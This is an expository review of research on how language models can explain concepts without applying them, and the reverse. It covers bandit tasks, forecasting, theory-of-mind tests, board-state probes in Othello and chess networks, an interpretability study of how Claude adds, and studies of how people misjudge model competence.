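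No one appears to have published a re-run of the benchmark on models from 2026. The closest test is in *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (November 2026), where the prompt gives a familiar word a new meaning and then asks a question that depends on it. GPT-6 Astra followed the new meaning on 99.8% of 1,244 items, GPT-5.6 Terra on 95.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 63.0%. With the new definition removed, the two OpenAI models went back to the ordinary meaning on about 98% of items, so the definition did change their answers. This test is easier than the potemkin test because the model doesn't have to recall the definition. The best models of late 2026 have almost no trouble with it, but a cheaper model from the same period still often fails.

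Models may also struggle with definitions. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (July 2026) tested models on judging definitions instead of writing them. The models could tell when a term appeared in the wrong context, but they were unreliable when the context was right and the definition was subtly incomplete. They also sometimes rejected correct definitions because of problems they had invented. A model that writes a textbook definition may therefore understand it less well than the wording suggests.

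### Working out the best choice and not taking it

Classifying poems is still a fairly verbal task. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested models on decisions, using a standard problem called a multi-armed bandit. The player has a row of buttons, each of which pays out at random around its own hidden average, and tries to collect as much as possible in 50 presses. A greedy player always presses the button that has paid best so far, and so misses a better button if it hasn't tried that button or got an unlucky payout from it.

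A well-known solution is the upper confidence bound rule, or UCB. It gives each button a score, commonly

$$\text{UCB}_a = \bar{r}_a + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_a}}$$

where $\bar{r}_a$ is the button's average payout so far, $n_a$ is how often the player has pressed it, and $t$ is the total number of presses. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. The player presses the button with the highest score.

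The sample prompt in the paper has five buttons. Green has given rewards of 0.3 and 0.24, blue 0.1, orange −0.5 and red 0.5, and nobody has pressed yellow. Red's UCB score is 0.5 + √(2 ln 5) ≈ 2.29. Green scores about 1.54, because its average is lower and its bonus is smaller after two presses. Yellow has $n_a = 0$, so its bonus is infinite and UCB selects it. A greedy player would press red, which has the highest average reward so far.

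Schmied and colleagues told Gemma 2 27B, a mid-sized open model that Google released in 2024, to write out the UCB rule, calculate the scores and then act on them. They ran 64 of these games. In 87% of its answers, the model's calculation picked out the right button. It then pressed that button only 21% of the time and made the greedy choice 58% of the time. (The paper's introduction puts the greedy share at 64%, but on either figure greedy choices were about three times as common as correct ones.)

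In a way, this is a clean case of explaining without doing, but the definitions make it narrower than it sounds. Schmied and colleagues count a choice as greedy if it has the highest UCB score among the buttons already tried. If that button also has the highest score overall, the choice counts as correct. So in every greedy mistake, the button with the highest score was one Gemma had never pressed, and Gemma calculated that it should try something new but pressed a button it had already tried.

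That also makes the calculation less impressive, since a model needs no arithmetic to see that an untried button comes first. A model that neglects one button can repeat the same mistake dozens of times in a single game, so the thousands of recorded choices are far from independent.

When the harness tried every button once at the start, Gemma 2 27B came close to matching UCB. This result fits this reading, since the model could use the information once it had it. When it had to explore ten buttons on its own, it pressed only 65% of them in 50 steps if it wrote out its reasoning, and about 25% if it didn't.

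Training also helped. Schmied and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward the two smaller Gemma models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, for reasoning that led to good payouts. This raised the share of buttons the 2-billion-parameter model tried by 12 percentage points. In another experiment, they trained models to imitate UCB's choices, with or without the written calculations. Both versions roughly matched UCB, so the models trained without the calculations had learned to choose well without practice at explaining their choices.

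*PaperGuide* (2026) repeats the measurement on Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model, with three buttons. The model worked out the best button in 13.7% of steps and then pressed it in 41.6% of those steps. Random guessing would have identified the best button 33% of the time, so the model must often have made mistakes in the calculation or failed to finish it. It had more trouble working out the best button than acting on its answer.

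Results from 2026 suggest that the gap is smaller in reasoning models but hasn't gone away. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) covers tasks that a model can't do without an outside tool, and compares whether the model recognises that it needs the tool with whether it calls it. The published measure is the share of cases where the model judges correctly but fails to act, minus the share where it judges wrongly but acts correctly. The difference was 42.58 percentage points for Qwen3-235B without reasoning and 1.96 for the version that reasons first. This fall means that failures to act on a correct judgement became much rarer, unless the opposite mismatch became common enough to offset them.

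Results on longer tasks are less encouraging. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (October 2026) reports that the largest source of error for every strong system tested, including a reasoning model, was failure to act on information it had read correctly. Some systems failed to combine facts, some followed irrelevant cues, and some chose the wrong next step. On simulated household tasks, a fast model called JEV read the situation almost perfectly. Telling it the next sub-goal raised its score by 16 points, but giving it more facts did not help as much.

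Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, found something similar in simple grid worlds, where agents often held the relevant information more reliably than their moves suggested. They note that measuring such a gap doesn't identify its cause. It also doesn't show how much the gap harms performance, which *STOCKTAKE* (2026) proposes to measure with a 26-week stock-ordering task. The task compares each agent with a program that has to work from the same noisy evidence. A comparison with a program that can see the hidden causes wouldn't distinguish an agent that couldn't have known them from one that knew and did nothing.

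### Forecasts that come with explanations

Forecasting is closer to what people want from a model. *Beyond Naïve Prompting* (Ashok, Williams and colleagues, 2025) used 71 tasks that each give a model a series of past numbers and a text it needs to forecast accurately. In one task, some of the past values are zero because of maintenance. The model should ignore those zeros when estimating the normal level, and continue the underlying trend.

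Each model first had to explain how the text should affect the forecast, and then give the forecast. Ashok and colleagues wrote a correct explanation for each task, and at least four of five independent checkers agreed with each one. Three model judges compared the models' explanations with the correct ones. On a sample that people also checked, the judges matched the human majority more than 91% of the time.

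To measure the forecasts, they used a score that compares the whole range of predicted values with what happened, where lower is better. A forecast counted as a success if the text cut the error by at least half in the part of the series that it should affect:

$$\frac{\text{error without the text} - \text{error with the text}}{\text{error without the text}} \geq 0.5$$

The *execution gap* is the share of tasks where the explanation was right and the forecast didn't reach this standard.

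Models with about 3 billion parameters got most of the explanations wrong, while those with about 14 billion or more got most of them right. The execution gap didn't shrink in the same way and persisted in the strongest models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both from late 2025, did best, with a correct explanation and a successful forecast in 75% of tasks. Ashok and colleagues found the same pattern with thresholds from 30% to 80%.

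No model made a successful forecast after a wrong explanation, so a reader who spotted a wrong explanation could safely ignore the forecast. For the two best models, at least three in four correct explanations came with a successful forecast, and this lower bound assumes that every explanation was correct. But the better a model gets at explaining, the less a correct explanation helps a reader decide which forecasts to trust. Suppose that a model explains 95 of 100 tasks correctly and succeeds in 75. Then 20 of its 25 failures also come with a correct explanation, so a correct explanation is only 1.25 times as likely with a success as with a failure (a likelihood ratio of 1/0.8).

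It isn't entirely clear what the execution gap consists of. Ashok and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro had fewer full successes than some much smaller models. Yet when they scored forecasts made without a requested explanation, Gemini had the lowest average error of all:

| Average forecast error | Without the text | With the text | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.457 | 0.108 | 76% |
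| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.509 | 0.114 | 78% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.504 | 0.271 | 46% |

The reductions can be calculated from the published averages. GPT-5.2 has one of the best records for turning explanations into forecasts, but on average it gained the least from the text. A few very bad forecasts could have lowered its average gain, and asking for an explanation may also change how a model forecasts. Still, someone choosing between these models would reach a different conclusion depending on which measure they used.

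Ashok and colleagues argue that the models can't simply be bad with numbers, because without the text they forecast about as well as a specialised program. That is a fair point, but it may not explain the whole gap. In another experiment, GPT-5.2 received the specialised program's forecast and only had to adjust it in light of the text. Its error fell from 0.271 to 0.167, a drop of 38%, so part of its trouble seems to have been producing good numbers from scratch. Explaining is also an easier task, as Ashok and colleagues acknowledge, because an explanation can be as short as "Ignore the zeros and continue the trend", while a forecast has to get every value about right.

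### Knowing what someone believes and predicting what they will do

*Theory of mind* is the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel, and to use this to make sense of what they do. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) tested these two abilities separately in October 2026. Their clearest results come from SimpleToM, a set of two-sentence stories in which a character lacks some piece of information. For example, a shopper might carry a sealed box of mouldy cereal to the till. The questions are whether she knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the box or report it, and whether paying would be reasonable.

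Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model that Meta released in 2024, answered 99.4% of the first kind of question correctly, but only 27.5% of the other two kinds combined. Each question has two possible answers, so random guessing would score about 50%, and guessing alone shouldn't produce a score so far below that. Llama seems to have answered as though the shopper knew what the reader knows, just after answering that she didn't. Saxena and colleagues list this type of mistake among the common ones.

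They then tested three ways to narrow the gap: putting an answered question from a related story in the prompt, reminding the model of the character's state of mind, and training the model very briefly on answered questions before each test question. The training adjusted a small set of added weights, which they reset afterwards.

| Llama-3.1-8B, correct answers | What will they do? | Was it reasonable? | Both |
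|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 28.9% | 26.2% | 27.5% |
| Answered example | 66.0% | 14.0% | 40.0% |
| Reminder and brief training | 69.7% | about 34% | 51.7% |

The 34% follows from the other two figures in its row. The gap between recognising beliefs and using them was 71.9 points. The example closed 12.5 points of that gap, and the reminder with training closed 24.2, about a third. Even then, the model was only about as accurate as a coin flip across both kinds of question combined.

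The reminder improved behaviour prediction more than the training did, raising the score to 63.2% by itself, compared with 37.1% for the training by itself. Llama had already identified the character's state of mind correctly almost every time, so the reminder contained nothing that it couldn't already say. This is good evidence that Llama had more ability than the plain test revealed. But the reminder also showed which fact mattered, and Ryle would have said that working this out is the hard part.

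The evidence that the answered example helped is less convincing, because it more than doubled the score for predicting behaviour but almost halved the score for judging it. The model may have copied something about the pattern of the example's answer that happened to suit one kind of question and not the other. Saxena and colleagues accept that their experiment doesn't rule out this sort of effect.

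The gap was also much smaller on other tests. On OpenToM, which has longer stories with several characters, it ranged from −0.8 to 8.5 points across the three models tested. On DynToM, where beliefs change over time, Qwen2.5-7B was 7.3 points better at reasoning about the changes than at identifying the states. Even with a correct table of everyone's mental states, the models' overall accuracy on DynToM remained between 14.5% and 42.2%, so the lack of a reminder can't have been the main problem on that test.

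None of the three models had more than about 20 billion parameters, and Saxena and colleagues leave open whether the largest models have the same gap. Llama's 27.5% is therefore not a result about the leading models of 2026, despite the paper's date.

### Right predictions and a wrong rule

So far the explanation has mostly been better than the action. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (Garnelo and Czarnecki, August 2026) includes a small experiment in which the explanation was often worse. Garnelo and Czarnecki gave Claude Opus 4.6 sixty points on a plane, each labelled with its class, and asked it to label new points and state the rule it had used. The classes formed shapes such as spirals, circles or a checkerboard, and the model couldn't use tools or run code. Garnelo and Czarnecki then drew the boundary the rule implied and compared it with the true one.

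In 6 of 20 tasks, the predictions and the stated rule both fitted the data. In 4, the predictions largely fitted but the rule didn't, although it sounded plausible. In the other 10, neither fitted.

The middle group likely arose because Claude was judging new points by their distance from labelled ones. Across the 20 shapes, its predictions agreed 91.0% of the time with a very simple method that gives each new point the label of its nearest neighbour, and slightly more often with a more sophisticated method that also relies on distance. If Claude was doing something like this, it had no neat rule to report. Similarly, someone who colours in a map by looking at the nearest labelled town can do it well without being able to write down an equation for the border. When asked for a rule, Claude gave one anyway, and in these four tasks the rule was wrong.

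The experiment can't confirm what happened inside the model, and the resemblance to nearest neighbours holds only for tables with two columns. Claude's accuracy fell as the number of columns grew. By about 16 columns, it did no better on most datasets than always guessing the most common class, while all eight conventional methods held steady or improved. When Garnelo and Czarnecki hid the answer in one of up to 60 columns, Claude could nearly always find it and copy it out, so the difficulty wasn't simply in reading the table.

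In four tasks, Claude predicted well but stated a wrong rule, which is the reverse of the execution gap. In the forecasting tasks, a wrong explanation never came before a successful forecast, whereas in this study a correct rule never went with poor predictions. A correct rule was therefore a good reason to trust Claude's predictions, but a wrong rule was a poor reason to dismiss them, since they were good in 4 of the 14 tasks where the rule was wrong. With so few tasks, it is hard to say how strongly a correct rule supports trusting the predictions. Claude stated a correct rule in 6 of the 10 tasks it predicted well and in none of the 10 it predicted poorly, but the true rate for poorly predicted tasks could still be as high as about 26%. Using that cautious figure, the likelihood ratio would be 0.6/0.26, or about 2.3.

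## What a model's internals show about its competence

In the spiral and checkerboard tasks, Claude's predictions resembled those of a distance-based method, but Garnelo and Czarnecki saw only its answers. A researcher with access to a model's internals can test whether it uses such a method. A language model turns its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, which change as they pass through the model's layers. Anyone who runs the model can record these numbers, but interpreting them is much harder. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, says that interpretation methods have lagged behind what models can do.

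An evaluator who could read the activations might learn whether a model that blundered had still kept track of the pieces, or whether a model that played well had used a method that would also work elsewhere. The move and the explanation are not enough to determine either.

### Reading a board out of a network

The standard tool is a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts one kind of fact from a model's activations. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, applied it to Othello, a game in which players place discs on an 8-by-8 board and turn over any opposing discs trapped between two of their own. They trained a small GPT-type network only on lists of moves from 20 million games of random legal play. Each move was one of 60 tokens, and they gave the network no information about the rules or the board. On new games, its top-ranked move was illegal 0.01% of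 the time. When they retrained it without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, the rate was 0.02%, so it couldn't have been reproducing memorized games.

To find out whether the network was tracking the board, they did the following:

1. They ran games through the network and recorded its activations after each move.
2. They trained a classifier to predict from those activations whether each square was empty, black or white. The network itself didn't change.
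3. They tested the classifier on positions it hadn't seen, and repeated the whole procedure on a network with random weights.
4. They altered the activations until the classifier read a slightly different board, and checked whether the network's moves changed to match.

The random network in step 3 is a control, because a powerful enough classifier could work out the board from the moves by itself. The classifier used here, which had one hidden layer, could not do this, since it misclassified about 26% of squares using the random network but only 1.7% using the best layer of the trained one.

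A simpler, linear classifier, which takes a weighted sum of the activations, misread more than 20% of the board's squares. A follow-up, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), found that a linear classifier works if it identifies whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, instead of whether the disc is black or white. A classifier can therefore fail because the researcher chose labels that don't match how the network represents the board.

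In step 4, Li and colleagues changed the network's activations to flip a single disc in its internal board. They compared the moves it predicted with the legal moves on the altered board. The two lists differed by 0.12 moves on average, compared with 2.68 when the activations were left unchanged. The intervention worked equally well for positions that no legal game can reach. The network was evidently using the information the classifier had read. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, later trained seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

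### Chess from game records alone

*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) did the same for chess, using 16 million human games from Lichess. The larger of its two models had 50 million parameters and read the game records one character at a time. Its moves were legal 99.8% of the time, and it won 64% of its games against Stockfish's weakest setting, rated roughly 1300.

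Karvonen used a separate linear probe for each square. For square $i$ at layer $l$, it calculates

$$P_{i,l} = \text{softmax}(A_l W_{i,l})$$

where $A_l$ is the list of 512 activations at that layer and $W_{i,l}$ is a table of weights that the probe learns. The softmax function turns the results into probabilities for 13 possibilities: six white pieces, six black pieces and an empty square. On 10,000 new games, the best probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly, or about one mistake in every four boards. On a random network they managed 74.7%.

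He then deleted a piece from the model's internal board, one it was about to move, and left the written game record unchanged. The deletion raised the share of the model's moves that were legal on a board without that piece from 40.5% to 92.0%. It also blurred the positions of other pieces, so it was less precise than removing a piece from a real board.

The activations also contained information about the players' skill. A probe could distinguish players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, against 69.3% for a probe on a random network. Karvonen averaged the activations from games between strong players, subtracted the average from games between weak ones, and added the result to the model's activations as it played. This raised its win rate from 16.7% to 43.2% in games that started with 20 random moves, but had little effect in ordinary games.

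This may help explain why gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct solved only half as many of Carlini's puzzles when the moves leading up to them were absurd. Karvonen's model is far smaller, but it too played worse after a silly opening, and this seems to be partly because it continued the game as weak players would. Its performance understated its competence, and changing its activations recovered some of the lost performance.

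The model is competent at chess but can't write a sentence about it, because its vocabulary is only the 32 characters that appear in game records. A judge who relied on explanations would have no evidence about its ability.

### Solutions that Leela finds and drops

Tracking the pieces is only part of playing well. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of planning in a network from Leela Chess Zero, the engine that Bhaskar and colleagues connected to a language model to make QUEEN. Jenner and colleagues removed the search program that Leela normally uses alongside the network, so the network had to choose each move in a single pass. It still reached a rating above 2600 on Lichess.

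In one of the puzzles Jenner and colleagues gave the chess network Leela, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. A network that only recognized promising sacrifices would not need information about h4 in particular to choose the knight move. Leela has separate activations for each square, so the researchers could replace those on one square with activations from a slightly different position and measure the effect on its choice of move. They did this for about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version of it didn't. In one of the later layers, replacing the activations on the square where the third move would land (counting both sides' moves) cut the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13% on average. Replacing those on other squares usually had a much smaller effect. A probe trained on Leela's activations could also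 predict the third move with 92% accuracy.

Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that Leela had solved, and they don't claim that it looks ahead in every position. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied Leela's failures. They passed the activations from each layer directly to the output stage to find out which move the network would have chosen if it had stopped there. In some puzzles, an earlier layer ranked the solution first, but the final layers replaced it with another move, even when the solution led to checkmate in two.

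Forgotten puzzles are chess puzzles that the network solves at an earlier layer but fails in its final output. The network failed about 1,140 of 10,000 test puzzles, and the published results imply that about 450 of those were forgotten. Some of the early solutions could be lucky guesses, since any of the 15 layers could produce the correct move by chance. But Jenner's tests gave similar results on a larger set of 8,648 forgotten puzzles, where a probe could still predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy. When the network evaluated the positions after the correct move and after the move it chose, it gave the side solving the puzzle a better chance of winning after the correct move in 97.0% of these puzzles.

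The final layers favoured safe moves, and the solutions were mostly sacrifices. When Sandmann and colleagues shifted the activations away from safe moves, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On the 10,000 test puzzles, the same change made it solve 519 that it had failed before and fail 129 that it had solved. An evaluator who had correctly identified the look-ahead and predicted that the unmodified Leela would play the winning move would have been wrong on every forgotten puzzle. This failure resembles the execution gap, except that no words are involved.

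### How Claude adds, and how it says it adds

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024 that can describe what it does. They built an approximate copy of it out of 30 million "features", many of which correspond to something recognisable, such as a number that ends in 6. They traced which features influenced which, then checked the important links by suppressing or swapping features in the real model.

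Claude added 36 and 59 using parallel paths. One path estimated the sum at around 92. Another worked out only the last digit, using the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

So Claude gave the correct answer, 95, and correctly explained how to add, but its account of how it had added was false. A grader who checked each arithmetical claim in the explanation would find nothing wrong. Lindsey and colleagues point out that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through whatever weight adjustments reduced its errors.

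A false self-report is therefore weak evidence against competence. Claude's adding ability carried over to tasks that don't look like arithmetic. The feature for "6 plus 9" became active when Claude completed a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the year can be calculated from the volume number and the journal's founding year. Swapping in the feature for "9 plus 9" changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998.

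Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are the successes. We can't tell from one sum how often Claude misdescribes its methods, let alone how often newer models do. Self-reports can also be informative. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) cites a finding that leading models predict their own behaviour better than other models predict it.

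Parfenova also tested whether chess explanations reflect how a model chose its move, without examining the model's internals. GPT-4.1-mini's explanations made its chosen move easy to identify, but mostly because they named the move or hinted at it. After she removed those references, the explanations were only slightly more useful than the board alone for identifying the move. An accurate account of how the model decided should have helped more than that.

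### Predicting well without the underlying law

The board-game experiments might suggest that a model which predicts well enough must have learned the structure behind its data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, argue that it often hasn't. They trained a network on 10 million simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. Then they trained it a little further, to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law gives this force as

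$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and its sun and $r$ is the distance between them. A program then searched for the formula that best matched the network's predictions. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and one of them, $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, didn't depend on distance at all. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities led the same program to Newton's law every time, so the task was possible.

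Predicting orbits arguably never required the network to calculate forces. Kepler predicted orbits very well from their shapes, decades before Newton. But his competence didn't extend to calculating forces, and neither did the network's.

Vafa and colleagues also devised a general test, which they call an *inductive bias probe*, although it doesn't read activations. It measures how a network generalises from a few examples. For Othello, they gave each board a random label of 0 or 1, trained the network on 100 labelled games, and looked at its predictions for others. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels. If $\hat{m}(x)$ is the prediction for a sequence of moves $x$, the two measures are

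$$R = P\big(\hat{m}(x) = \hat{m}(x') \mid \text{same board}\big), \qquad D = 1 - P\big(\hat{m}(x) = \hat{m}(x') \mid \text{different boards}\big)$$

with the published scores rescaled so that 0 means no information about the board and 1 is perfect. A network that thinks in terms of the board should treat two sequences alike when they lead to the same position, and otherwise keep them apart.

They also tested whether the networks could learn new tasks, such as saying which colour has more discs. These are the results for the transformer:

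| | Without training on games | After training on games |
|---|---|---|
| Same board, same prediction ($R$) | 0.708 | 0.703 |
| Different boards, different predictions ($D$) | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Accuracy at saying which colour has more discs | 75.4% | 95.6% |

Training on 20 million games taught the transformer nothing useful about the board by the first two measures, but a great deal by the third. This conflict may come partly from $D$, which penalises a network for treating two similar boards alike even if it can tell them apart. Still, Vafa and colleagues found across the five designs they tested that networks with better scores tended to learn the new tasks better, though the correlations ranged from about 0.46 to 0.97 depending on the task.

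Vafa and colleagues' explanation of the low scores is more convincing than the scores. The networks tended to lump together boards that allow the same legal moves. When the researchers trained one to reconstruct the whole board, the result often had some discs wrong but still allowed exactly the right set of legal moves. The network had learned as much of the board as its original task required. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' findings, since a network can hold most of the board in its activations and still not rely on it for a new purpose.

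They also ran a small test on three reasoning models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's positions at 450 moments, with the force at 10 of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. Most results were poor, though the models' training text must have included Newton's law many times. But the prompt didn't label the numbers as forces, so the models may have failed to recognise the problem rather than failed to apply the law.

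### Do internal measures predict performance better?

No published study seems to test whether probes predict a model's performance better than the accuracy of its explanations does. The closest work, mostly from 2026, compares probes with *stated confidence*, the model's own estimate of how likely it is to be right.

Probes usually do better than a model's stated confidence. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found this for linear probes in all three domains tested. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) found the same on four sets of factual questions, with reasoning models of up to 14 billion parameters. However, stated confidence may be a weak baseline, because it changes with the wording of the request. Most benchmarks use only one wording, according to *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*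 (2026).

Some of the information a probe provides can be obtained without access to the model's internals. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, using the probe to choose among several answers was hardly better than taking the most common answer. The probe also missed wrong answers that the model gave consistently, which are the errors a user most needs to catch. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that early in a model's reasoning, activations add little to a prediction based on the question's difficulty, although they can still help distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

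Many of these studies score a measure by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) tested models on multi-step arithmetic problems, secretly replacing the answer to an earlier step with a wrong one. In five small models, a probe detected the wrong step with an AUROC of at least 0.98, but the same probe scored between 0.47 and 0.53 at predicting whether that step would harm the final answer. The models' stated confidence didn't help predict this either, because almost all their ratings were very high or very low, with similar error rates for both.

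This result is narrow because Goel and colleagues trained the probe to detect a wrong step and then applied it to problems that all contained one, so it had little to distinguish. A probe trained to predict failure might have done better.

*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports a similar gap for medical cases. A probe on Qwen 2.5 7B separated hazardous cases from harmless ones with an AUROC of 98.2%, while the model's written answers caught 45.1% of the hazards. The paper calls this a 53-percentage-point gap between what the model knows and what it does, but the two figures measure different things. A probe with the same AUROC could also catch only 45% of hazards if its threshold for flagging a case were high enough. The model probably missed hazards it could have caught, but the difference between the two figures doesn't show how many.

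The best results come from measures that follow the model's actual method. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, asked Llama-3-8B questions such as whether an item's price was between two limits. They located the part of the activations that held the key intermediate result, copied it into other prompts that the model had answered correctly, and checked whether the model gave the same answer there. If it did, they predicted that the original answer was correct.

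On familiar prompts, an ordinary probe predicted correctness slightly better than the transplant method, with an AUROC of 0.955 against 0.907. When researchers changed the way currency was written in the prompts, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.627 and the transplant method's fell to 0.856. The transplant method did best in 8 of 10 such tests. But it requires researchers to know roughly how the model solves the task, which they rarely do. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) notes that most successful explanations of this sort come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs.

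### Unused information and closed models

A probe can find information that the model never uses. When Goel and colleagues had the models redo the corrupted step, the probe flagged problems far less often, but the final answers didn't improve by as much. The signal the probe detected may not have caused the mistakes. *Not One Belief* (2026) repeats an older warning that a probe can learn to do the task itself. Both problems are reasons to alter the activations and check how the output changes, as Li and colleagues and Karvonen did, before treating a successful probe as evidence of competence.

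Most evaluators can't examine the internals of the leading commercial models, because the companies don't release the weights. Vafa and colleagues couldn't run their full test on o3, Claude or Gemini partly for this reason. Evaluators without the weights have to guess how a model produces its answers, often by analogy with people.

For chess, asking a model to write out the board is a partial substitute for inspecting its activations. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark in which a language model reads a list of moves and writes out the final position. *Tracking World States with Language Models* (2025) suggests grading such answers by comparing the moves allowed in the written position with those allowed in the real one, so that errors count more if they would affect play more. A model that writes out the final positions of long, unfamiliar games correctly must be able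 to track the board, but an outside evaluator can't tell whether a model that gets them wrong still has an accurate board in its activations.

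## How people misjudge competence from explanations

Most people who use a language model can't examine its activations, so they read a few of its answers and decide what else to trust it with. For example, a reader might see a clear explanation of how a knight can attack two pieces at once and conclude that the model would spot such a chance in a game. That reader is assuming that whoever can explain an idea can usually use it.

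Judging competence from explanations works fairly well with people, because human skills cluster in familiar ways. Someone who can do calculus can nearly always do long division. Few readers know how skills cluster in a language model, so they assume the human pattern applies. *Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims* (2024) cites a psychological account in which people start from their knowledge of humans when reasoning about unknown agents, because that knowledge is the most readily available. It warns that AI experts are also inclined to do this.

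### How closely people apply the human pattern

In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted what GPT-4o would choose in a series of decision problems. Their average predictions were much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found something similar for problem difficulty. On 414 problems from an international school mathematics test, people got 67% right and ChatGPT 3.5 got 82%. The problems that people found hard were about as hard as the others for ChatGPT, but participants expected it to do worse on them. When the share of people who failed a problem rose by 10 percentage points, participants' estimate of another person's chance of success fell by about 6.5 points, and their estimate of ChatGPT's fell by about 3.2.

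People also tend to assume that an AI system will outperform them. For *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), Kelly, Kumar and colleagues had 203 people answer sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics in January 2023. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of either another person or an AI system. The researchers had chosen AI systems that were about as accurate on each topic as the people. Participants who received no feedback expected an AI system to beat them by 3.0 questions per set, and another person to beat them by 0.8.

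Other participants learned the true scores after each set. Even they expected an AI system's scores on the four topics to rise and fall together more than a person's would, though the actual patterns were about the same for both. People seem to assume that a machine, like a person, has a general level of ability, and to apply this assumption more strictly to machines than to each other. Under that assumption, one impressive explanation from a system leads people to expect more of it on everything else.

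### From one answer to the next

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people generalise from a single answer. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, including law, chemistry and keeping track of football players who swap positions. The survey collected 18,972 judgements, 15 per person.

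Most randomly chosen pairs of questions did not change anyone's estimate, so the researchers used a program to find pairs that would. Mistakes affected people more than correct answers did. A small language model trained on the survey put the chance of a changed estimate at 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

A more capable model can do worse in practice if people trust it on tasks it can't do. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which people learn first. A user who tries the first model will give it only arithmetic and get no wrong answers. A user who sees the second handle multivariable calculus will assume that it can do single-variable calculus too. If that user asks equal numbers of questions of all three kinds, a third of the answers will be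 wrong.

To test real models, they scored how well people's expectations matched each model's results. If $y$ is 1 when the model answers correctly and 0 when it doesn't, and $b$ is a person's estimate of the chance that it will, the score for one question is

$$\ell_\alpha = yb + \alpha(1-y)(1-b)$$

where $\alpha$ is how much a wrong answer matters relative to a right one. Someone with a given $\alpha$ should use the model only when $b$ is at least $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$. That threshold is 50% when $\alpha$ is 1, and 99% when $\alpha$ is 99. Vafa and colleagues scaled the totals to lie between 0 and 1. They took $b$ from the small model trained on the survey, so nobody actually had to decide when to use GPT-4.

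| Match with people's expectations | 50% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| Llama-2 (7B) | 0.494 | 0.388 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.392 |

Of the eight models tested, GPT-4 had the best score at the 50% threshold and the worst at 99%, though the reversal is small. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on questions the model gets wrong, so it is roughly the average doubt people have about the model's answers to those questions. People would give GPT-4 a little over a 60% chance of being right on the questions it gets wrong, and Alpaca a percentage point or two less on its own failures. The scaling also removes any credit GPT-4 would get for making fewer mistakes. The result therefore shows that people were no better, and perhaps slightly worse, at anticipating the stronger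 model's failures, but it doesn't show that a cautious user would be safer with Alpaca.

One published example is close to a case of a model explaining a subject correctly but failing to apply it. Llama-2 (70B) correctly answered that Hume based morality on sympathy. People who saw this answer became more confident that the model could tell in which of two short stories the main character does something clearly wrong, but it got that question wrong.

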